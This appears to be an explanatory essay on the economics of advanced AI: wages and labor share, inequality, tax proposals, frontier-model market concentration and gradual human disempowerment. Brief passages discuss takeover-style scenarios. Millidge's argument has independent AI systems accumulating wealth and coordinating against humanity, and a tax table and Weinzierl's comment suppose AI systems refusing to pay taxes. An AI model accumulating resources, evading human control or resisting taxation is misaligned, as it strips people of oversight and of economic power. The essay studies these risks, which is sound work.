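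This would not stop growth, because the rest of the economy could still expand. Its effect on wages depends on how people spend their extra income. If they spend a constant share of it on human performers, carers and craftspeople, wages keep rising and the labor share never reaches zero. Hanson found the same when he reserved some jobs for people. If people instead soon have enough of these services, such work is supplementary and its pay levels off. Surveys of current preferences are weak evidence of what people would buy if they were a hundred times richer and machines were far better.

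Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling all labor and compute doubles output. Limits on rare earth minerals or land could prevent that. Constant returns can also fail in consumption, because richer people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment, and compete for goods such as status that nobody can produce more of. Restrepo's additive formula and the no-AGI-zone proof both rest on this assumption, so the objection affects his reassurance about wages as much as his warning about the labor share.

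Their remaining objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Chips are expensive to make, and the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% around 2000 to 8% around 2010. If AI stays more expensive than people in many jobs, firms will not buy the compute to automate them, and total compute may stop growing while wages are still well above Restrepo's endpoint. Thompson and colleagues cite Svanberg and colleagues' estimate that people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI performance is a 92% cut each year, so the objection looks weaker for work that general-purpose AI can do than for work that needs specialized vision systems.

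### An hour of work in compute

Restrepo's formula can be used to estimate the ceiling in dollars. He puts the computing power of one human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second in one passage, and starts the range at $10^{15}$ in another. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$. Suppose that renting one costs $2 an hour, a round number for illustration rather than a market price. Replacing an hour of human work then costs $2 at $10^{15}$ operations a second, $20 at $10^{16}$ and $2,000 at $10^{18}$. The lowest figure is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the highest is more than almost anyone earns.

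Even this range understates the uncertainty. A program may need far less computing than a brain for the same task, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, or far more. Physical jobs also need a robot. The estimates of brain power do at least suggest how far away a negligible labor share could be. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second, a figure based on data from early 2023. Eight billion brains at $10^{15}$ each have 8,000 times as much. (Lichtenberg gives $10^{18}$ as the capacity of all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's chapter it is the upper estimate for one.)

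Software could close that gap faster than chip factories can. If the price of AI performance kept falling 13-fold a year, the $2,000 hour would cost about $12 after two years, as long as the rent for a chip stayed at $2 an hour. But the rent might rise, because if a chip at that price could do the work of a $50-an-hour engineer, firms would bid it up until manufacturers had made enough chips to bring it down. Human pay could remain high during that shortage, because compute would be expensive too.

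## Who would receive the income that no longer goes to workers?

The income that workers lose goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. As labor's share of income falls, the distribution of income becomes more like the distribution of wealth, which is much less equal. For example, if two households each earn $80,000 a year from work and one also owns $1 million in shares, a shift of income from wages to profits widens the gap between them.

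| Wage per household | Return on shares | Income without savings | Income with savings | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 5% | $80,000 | $130,000 | 76% |
| $40,000 | 13% | $40,000 | $170,000 | 38% |
| $4,000 | 20% | $4,000 | $204,000 | 4% |

The two households' combined income hardly changes, but the income of the one without savings falls from more than 60% of the other's to 2%. By then, that household has almost nothing left to save.

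About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1%. If everyone lived on the dividends from those shares, people in the top 1% would receive on average 54 times the mean income, and people in the poorer half would receive 2% of it. Owning an ordinary house would not help much, because a house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy.

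### Why inequality could keep growing

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, each additional machine makes the existing ones less valuable and raises wages. In the toy economy with an elasticity of 0.5, increasing the number of machines from 100 to 400 cuts their owners' combined income from 500 to 320. With an elasticity of 2, the same investment raises it to 1,500. Full automation would push the elasticity at least that high, so accumulation by the rich would no longer limit the inequality it creates.

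Differences in saving and returns would then compound. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 20% a year and saves nine-tenths of it, while another has $100,000, earns 15% and saves half. The richer family starts with ten times as much wealth and has about 160 times as much after 30 years.

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns on their investments, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. New entrepreneurs currently keep old fortunes from dominating, but if AI systems become the entrepreneurs, the owners of those systems would receive the gains from new businesses too. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines that make their workers more productive.

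The essay concludes that a high, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop this, and that it would have to be global. If one country raised its tax and investors put all their new money into another, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade if capital earned 5% a year, and in a year at most if it earned 100%. Robot factories could also operate where there are no skilled workers, and perhaps in international waters or space. A successful tax haven might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

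Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because saving drives growth in an automated economy. After economists responded, Trammell and Patel added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would share income without discouraging saving. They still prefer to tax capital because a consumption tax lets ownership, and the power that comes with it, become ever more concentrated.

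Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Labor's share can approach zero only if investors find it worthwhile to keep adding machines, no matter how many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a 3% return, the return on new machines must never fall below 33% a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income. This is a good reason to doubt that labor's share will reach zero, but a capital share of 80% would still make income far more unequal than it is now.

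Albrecht raises a more serious objection, that the tax would reduce investment and therefore wages. In the toy economy with an elasticity of 1, free investment led to 400 machines, each earning its cost of 2.5, and a wage of 10. If the government takes half of what machines earn, a machine must earn 5 before tax to be worth building. Investors stop at 100 machines, and the wage falls to 5. The tax raises 250, or 2.5 per worker, so even if workers receive all of it, each has 7.5 instead of 10. A global agreement would not solve this problem, because owners could still spend their money instead of investing it.

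Albrecht thinks the tax would also fail workers in a fully automated economy. The argument is weaker there because wages would no longer depend on the number of machines, so the tax would slow growth without lowering wages. The case for taxing capital therefore gets stronger as automation proceeds, but taxing it too early could hurt the workers the tax is meant to help.

### Would today's owners stay in charge?

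Rudolf Laine argued about a year before Trammell and Patel that capital will matter more than ever after AGI. He reasoned that talent is currently hard to buy because exceptional people are rare, hard to recognize, and often more interested in their own projects than in a salary. With AI, anyone who can pay for the compute can run thousands of copies of a worker that does the same work. Money would therefore buy results more reliably than ever, while people without money would lose the chance to rise that their labor now gives them.

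Laine does not think this has to mean poverty, since governments could pay everyone an income. He compares the best case to a richer and more unequal Norway that lives on AI instead of oil, where hardly anyone can change their position. He worries more that states and companies would have less reason to care about people. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Astral Codex Ten's response to Laine, summarizes his argument about wealth as the claim that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will become permanent. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to widen instead, because good advice does not let small investors buy into private companies.

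Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that today's owners would keep their share. Landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. In many countries this happened peacefully. Factories and railways paid far better than land, and most of the gains went to the people who built them. Shareholders could try to avoid this by buying index funds, but these miss companies that are new, private or able to grow without outside money.

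Millidge also argues that even a small leak of wealth to independent AI systems would eventually deprive human owners of most of their share. If they lose 1% of their share in each "economic generation", they have half of it left after 69 generations. But the result depends heavily on how large the leak is and what it is a share of. If 1% of the owners' new wealth leaks each time the economy doubles, they still own half of all wealth after 138 doublings. If half of their new wealth leaks, which is closer to Millidge's guess about the past, they own less than half of all wealth by the third doubling.

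Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy has a weakness. The aristocrats lost their position to people who could legally own factories, while AI systems cannot own property today. Millidge also concedes that companies have little direct incentive to build agents that work for their own benefit. He wants governments to prevent AI populations that can copy and support themselves without people. If governments succeed, the entrenched human hierarchy that Laine describes is the more likely danger.

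Legal ownership might still give people little control. Investors already know much less than managers about what happens inside a company, and they would know even less if AI systems ran it. Millidge thinks people could pass the point of no return while they still legally owned everything. He also warns that independent AI systems would have a reason to coordinate against humanity if people confiscated everything they produced. Anyone who expects such a conflict has little reason to rely on shares or taxes for income.

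### Taxes, shares and promises

The main proposals for sharing AI's income mostly assume that courts and tax authorities still work.

| Proposal | What it draws on | Who must enforce it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global capital tax | Wealth or the return on it | Governments acting together | Capital flight and slower investment |
| Consumption tax | Household spending | National tax authorities | Evasion, and ownership stays concentrated |
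| Tax on AGI's capital | Wealth that AI systems control | A government they cannot resist | They might refuse to pay |
| Token tax | Sales of AI services to consumers | Tax authorities, with cloud companies as auditors | Users can run models privately |
| Public ownership of compute | Profits from chips, data centers or shares | The government, as owner | Concentrates power in the state |
| Windfall Clause | Extremely large company profits | Courts, under a contract | Companies have to volunteer |

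Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, begin with the problem that governments rely on taxing wages. In their model, the most a government can raise from a labor tax, as a fraction of output, is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y}=\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}$$

where $s$ is the labor share and $\varepsilon$ measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their pay. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when workers receive two-thirds of income, 18% when they receive a fifth and 5% when they receive a twentieth. US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of output. Once the labor share fell below about 29%, even the highest-yielding tax on wages could not replace them.

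Korinek and Lockwood would therefore shift first to taxing consumption. Suppose someone has $1,000 and can earn 10% by waiting a year. With a 50% tax on top of prices, the money buys $667 of goods now or $733 next year, so waiting still brings 10% more. A 50% tax on the investment return would leave only 5%. People would also pay the consumption tax when they spend wealth they already hold. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a 37.5% rate could replace all current US taxes. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax that they could raise.

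They also favor taxing economic rents, such as income from unimproved land, because nobody can respond to the tax by producing less land. Trammell and Patel agree, but point out that natural resources receive only a small share of income, which limits how much such a tax can raise.

A consumption tax would fail if AI systems came to control most of the capital and used its output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model this case by treating AI as a growing forest and asking how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With different assumptions about people's preferences and 20% growth, the best rate is 11%.

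In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School asks why AI systems that people did not control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting model leaves this question open because it assumes that a government can collect the tax. If people remain in charge, Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital. Most countries already tax capital, and he thinks doing so helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. He is more concerned about displaced workers, and would rather subsidize meaningful work than rely on a universal basic income.

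Other proposals tax AI more directly. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on these bills. The AI company would pay it to the government of the country where the customer is. Argentina or Greece could then collect revenue from models that run on American servers. Cloud companies would check the token counts. If that failed, the tax authority would base the tax on typical usage or, as a last resort, have auditors inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues admit that only the audits would work today.

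Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use, to avoid discouraging investment. But business use matters most for jobs, and a company that replaced its staff with AI would pay no token tax. The tax would therefore raise money from consumers but do little to even out the tax treatment of workers and machines, which is one of the aims Irwin and colleagues give for such taxes. They also say that a token tax would hold steady as models become more efficient, unlike a tax on computing operations. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a tax set as a percentage of the bill would shrink when prices fall.

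A company or household could avoid the tax by running an open model on its own hardware, unless governments tracked advanced chips. Small countries might be afraid to impose the tax, because the United States threatened tariffs when European governments taxed digital services.

A tax on compute itself would be easier to audit, but it would discourage companies from building data centers, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve it for an economy that AI systems dominate. A government that owns compute, or shares in the companies that do, receives part of the profits without taxing investment. A 20% stake pays little if AI stalls and a great deal if it transforms the economy, which is when revenue from taxing wages would collapse. The government has to buy early, though, because the price will later include the expected profits. Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which the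 state owns all capital and AI-run firms still compete. They think this could be efficient, but they prefer private ownership because it spreads power more widely.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on companies instead of the state. A company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for instance more than 1% of world output, which is over $1 trillion a year today. A company may be willing to sign while such profits are unlikely, because the expected cost is low. But companies can refuse to sign, and one that signs can postpone paying by reinvesting its income instead of reporting a profit. The clause would also pay out nothing if competition passed AI's gains on to customers and no company made profits that large.

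## Is frontier AI a winner-take-all industry?

Whether the Windfall Clause would pay out depends partly on the structure of the AI industry. Economists who study industries ask whether one company will dominate the supply of the most capable models or several will compete with thin margins.

People call several situations "winner-take-all". In a natural monopoly, such as a city's water pipes, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. In other markets, firms take turns leading, and each earns high profits only until a rival overtakes it. Political power becomes a concern when one firm leads for so long that it can use its profits to influence governments or control what people read. A regulator might cap a natural monopoly's prices but not intervene in a market where the lead keeps changing.

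### One training bill, many users

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe an industry in which training a model costs a great deal, adapting it to each use costs less, and running it costs little. As a hypothetical example, training could cost a company $10 billion a year and serving each user could cost $50.

| Users | Training cost per user | Running cost per user | Average cost |
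|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| 100 million | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| 1 billion | $10 | $50 | $60 |

A newcomer with 10 million users has to charge over 17 times as much as a company with a billion users to break even. Two companies with 500 million users each have an average cost of $70 per user, compared with $60 for one company serving all billion. This market is therefore a natural monopoly, but customers might gladly pay the extra $10 to have a choice of supplier.

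The number of companies that can survive depends on how fast training costs grow compared with the market. If a billion users pay $150 each and running the models costs $50 billion, $100 billion is left for training. That is enough for ten companies that each spend $10 billion on training, three that spend $30 billion, or one that spends $90 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, this market would go from ten companies to one in two years. But if the money available for training also tripled every year, there would still be room for ten. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or the money available for training will grow faster.

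The example also assumes that the price stays at $150. If the models are interchangeable, each company can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, until the price reaches $50 and nobody recovers the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to it. But low prices today are weak evidence against a monopoly later because, as they point out, many digital platforms competed fiercely and lost a lot of money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

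### What could keep a leader ahead

The same AI model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. These economies of scope favor large general-purpose developers over companies that serve a single industry. Users also tend to stay with a product they know.

Korinek and Vipra think the loop between customers and data that Dafoe described matters less for AI models than for search engines or social networks, because user data are not the main way models improve. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that the loop can even help a company that is behind. If the first million conversations improve a model much more than the hundredth million, the smaller company's model improves more with each new user.

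Chips and talent are harder to obtain. In early 2024, Wells Fargo analysts estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data center graphics processors. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Even so, Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

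Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, could make it harder for new companies to enter the industry. Google, for example, designs AI chips, trains models and builds them into Gmail. Such a company could deny its rivals chips, data or access to customers. It could also charge less, because its chip and model divisions don't each need to add a profit margin.

The advantage most specific to AI is that a company can use its best model to develop the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. In the growth models' research equation, $\phi$ measures how much existing knowledge helps further discovery. The leader pulls away if $\phi$ is positive, and the follower catches up if it is negative. Followers can also copy published methods, so Korinek and Vipra suggest making companies share research results. They warn that sharing results,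 like releasing open models, could become too dangerous once AI poses severe safety risks.

### What a monopolist would charge

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, assume that a foreign company already has a monopoly on AI and ask what happens to a country that buys from it. The paper is a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume. In their main model, businesses in one sector replace all their less-skilled workers with AI. These workers crowd into the other sector, where their wages fall.

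The monopolist charges each business an access fee $\phi$ (unrelated to the $\phi$ of the growth models) and a usage fee for each unit it produces. The highest usage fee a business will accept is

$$p_{\max} = m\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)} - c$$

where $m$ is the cost of producing a unit without AI, $F$ is the business's other fixed cost, $c$ is the skilled labor that each unit still needs with AI, and $\sigma$ measures how easily customers switch between businesses. Suppose $m$ is $10, $c$ is $4, $F$ is $100,000 and $\sigma$ is 2. Without an access fee, the monopolist can charge $6 a unit. If the government caps the usage fee at $4, the monopolist can add an access fee of $25,000, and businesses will still just be willing to use AI. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both fees.

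Such a monopoly can leave the whole country worse off than it was without AI. Suppose a unit cost $12 to produce before AI, and lower wages have since cut the cost of producing it without AI to $10. A business that uses AI and pays the $6 usage fee also has a unit cost of $10. If people spend half their income on this sector, and payments to the monopolist reduce national income by 10% (measured in the other sector's prices), purchasing power is multiplied by $\sqrt{12/10}\times 0.9$, or about 0.99. If competition instead cut the fee to $1, the unit cost would be $5, and purchasing power would rise by 39% even with the same fall in income.

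In many models, expensive AI protects the workers it would replace. In this model, each business either uses AI or does not, so a slightly higher fee raises the prices those workers pay without bringing back their jobs. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". There are exceptions, such as when the other sector needs skilled and less-skilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

The result depends on the profits leaving the country. Athey and Scott Morton suggest the model may also be a useful approximation where the profits stay in the country but go to only a few people. They do not try to show that a monopoly will arise, and they note that open models could prevent one.

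### Decisions that move to headquarters

AI could also centralize decisions within the businesses that use it, regardless of how many companies sell it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), another chapter of the NBER volume, begins with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put it into words, so they have to make the decisions themselves.

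Brynjolfsson and Hitzig restate this in terms of ownership. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so people put more effort into an asset if they own it. A café manager who owns the café benefits from learning the neighborhood's tastes even if the relationship with the chain breaks down. If headquarters owns the café, the manager doesn't have that fallback and puts in less effort. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, and the manager is the better owner.

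AI can turn that knowledge into data and model weights, which headquarters can own and copy. With two cafés, central ownership is then certain to produce more value if

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and $\alpha$ is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could realize alone. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, coordination has to make the effort more than 1.3 times as valuable. If it is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5.

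AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés. In a chain of 100 with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the threshold is 2.2 if headquarters can process information from only half the cafés, and 1.1 if it can do so for all of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and bake. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. But these trends began long before modern AI, and chains also grew by buying competitors, so this evidence is only suggestive.

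The chapter describes several forces that could keep decisions local. AI may continue to struggle with rare situations and physical skills. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Even AI systems cannot write contracts that cover every situation, so some may need the authority to act alone. Competition law may limit the size of companies, and people may insist on human judges or pilots. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

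In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb replies that much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. AI could give that knowledge to a restaurant owner, who would then no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move in this direction, but think coordination will still favor centralization when local decisions depend heavily on one another. Which effect is stronger probably varies by industry.

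Goldfarb's more optimistic outcome depends on widespread access to AI, which is more likely if several companies sell competing models. A restaurant owner who leaves a franchise but has only one AI supplier may come to depend on that supplier much as they depended on the franchise's headquarters.

### Racing to be first

Writers on AI risk assumed a winner-take-all contest well before there was much of a market for AI models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between $n$ teams in which only the first AI matters. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

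A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

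$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with $\mu$, because a team gains little from cutting corners when skill matters more. The formulas for all three information cases give these probabilities of disaster when $\mu$ is 2 and $e$ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
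|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes this race more dangerous, because when teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With $\mu$ at 5 and $e$ at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

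*AI race*, an encyclopedia-style page on an effective altruism site, notes that the model applies to any technology where the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. A company that could still earn good profits after coming second would have a low $e$ and less reason to cut corners on safety. But companies choose their level of safety based on what they expect. A company that believes the winner will take everything will still cut corners, even if frontier AI turns out to be an ordinary competitive industry.

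The model also puts safety in conflict with competition policy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which would make a race safer in most of their cases but could create the monopoly that Athey and Scott Morton warn about. Sharing technology or agreeing on common aims would lower $e$ without reducing the number of suppliers.

### Prices, rankings and open models

By 2026, public model rankings looked more like a contest for temporary leadership than a monopoly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it beat the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By November 17, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. But public rankings can't show a lead that a company keeps for internal use, which is the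 kind that drives the intelligence feedback loop.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of text from its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months. Epoch AI later estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year, which suggests that the trend continued. A monopolist whose costs were falling quickly would usually cut its prices too, so the gap between price and running cost is a better test of competition. In 2024, many observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs.

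Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can charge for all but their newest abilities. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The lag is longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Two months earlier, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had reported a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so the estimate from private benchmarks may be closer to the lag customers experience.

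In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that US firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Whatever its security benefits, such a ban would reduce the competition American developers face.

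Revenue has been more concentrated than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, both selling products based on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. A year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. These figures are too old to show who leads now, but they suggest that customers do not immediately switch to the highest-ranked model.

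Stock-market investors seem to expect large profits. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. To give investors a 5% annual return at that price, the company would eventually have to earn about $88 billion a year, which it could not do if competition kept prices close to running costs. Profits that large would not require a monopoly, since a few companies with somewhat different products could all be very profitable in a large enough market.

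The evidence for concentration is stronger for compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In these conditions, companies that own scarce chips and data centers can earn high rents even if the developers who use them compete fiercely.

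A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI* that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60. If AI made research ten times faster and followers still needed four months to catch up, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

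## Would citizens lose political power if their work were not needed?

Competition between AI companies would limit what they could charge, but it would not restore demand for the workers AI had replaced. Brynjolfsson's *Turing Trap* raised this worry about workers, and since 2025 two works have developed it into a theory of how societies could stop serving their people. The theory combines an economic claim about jobs with a political claim about why governments treat people well, and the political claim has much weaker support.

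### Institutions that need people

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilization because organizations will keep replacing them with cheaper and better AI. This could happen without AI systems seeking power and suddenly seizing it, as they do in most stories about losing control to AI.

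The argument starts from the fact that companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Being needed gives people leverage, because they can quit, strike or refuse to fight, and this helps keep institutions in line with what people want. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Once AI can fill these roles, the argument goes, competition pushes every organization to use it instead, and people lose that leverage.

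People matter to the economy both as workers and as customers. Household spending makes up roughly two-thirds of US output, and more than half of national income is pay for work, so wages are the main way most people influence what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues borrow Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of worker-replacing machines, which move income away from wages, and add people's role as customers and the effects on the state and culture. If AI systems also decide what to buy and where to invest, companies will produce less and less for people.

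Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If people receive all of an economy's income today, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 2%. This is relative disempowerment, though they may live better than ever. Disempowerment becomes absolute if whoever receives the other 98% bids up the price of land, energy or food until people cannot afford what they need, or if people lose all say over their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that condition to cattle on an industrial farm.

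Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people could stop working without losing their share of income to AI. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, so the human share stays at 100%. Households could keep buying two-thirds of US output even if wages vanished, though a few rich households would do most of the buying. If AI systems did earn wages, firms could copy them until their pay covered only the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. One reply was that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson's objection is still strong against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it doesn't show that people without capital would have any. Davidson agrees that economic power would become much more concentrated.

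The paper's gloomiest claim is that losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies that earn their profits from AI pay a growing part of the state's taxes and lobby for rules that suit them. Those rules let them automate more, which makes the state depend on them more. How far such a loop goes depends on its strength. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic weight, each point costs them $a$ points of political influence, and each point of political influence costs them another $b$ points of economic weight. As long as $ab$ is below 1, their total economic loss is

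$$\frac{10}{1-ab}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the loss stops at 13 points. If both are 0.9, it stops at 53, and if their product is 1 or more, it never stops. Nobody has estimated either number. Davidson asks why the loops would not instead preserve the current balance of power, since people start with the wealth, the votes and the cultural influence.

### AI as a new kind of oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They hold that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling.

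Schools illustrate the first reason. Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. A 30% tax on those earnings brings in $15,000, which more than covers the cost. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $5,000, the tax brings in $1,500 and the government loses $8,500 on each pupil. Drago and Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone will have an incentive to fund the schools. The lost revenue follows from the smaller gain in earnings, but the prediction that schools will close is a political one, because governments also pay for things that bring in no money, such as care for the very old.

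Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from a resource, usually oil, instead of taxes on their people. They expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and now has more use for its people's work. An oil state also needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, while AI would keep improving and could replace all of these people.

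The comparison with oil states is imperfect because an oil state can neglect its people and sell to foreigners, while the world as a whole has no outside buyers. Drago and Laine answer that the rich and powerful have other goals, such as military security or settling Mars, and that much of the economy could serve those. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models a case in which owners would suffer too. Mass production is cheap because it has many customers, so if AI eliminates skilled workers' jobs, demand for mass-produced goods may fall and reduce owners' profits. Owners therefore have some reason to keep people solvent, but it is weak, because a manufacturer who gives customers $100 and gets it back in sales gains nothing unless the extra volume makes production much cheaper.

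### What oil did to governments

Political scientists have tested whether oil harms government, and their results are more divided than the analogy suggests. Their theories also conflict, with some predicting that oil-rich rulers will buy loyalty with generous welfare and others that a small clique will keep the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, give an example of each. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109, down from 263, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

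Irwin and colleagues use the oil analogy to argue for their token tax. But they list Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those mortality figures. They also want governments to pass the tax while governments still have an incentive to care about citizens. Yet a government that relied on token taxes would get its revenue from AI, which is supposed to be what removes that incentive.

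Oman also shows that welfare and power are separate questions. Its people became much healthier without gaining the ability to replace their ruler.

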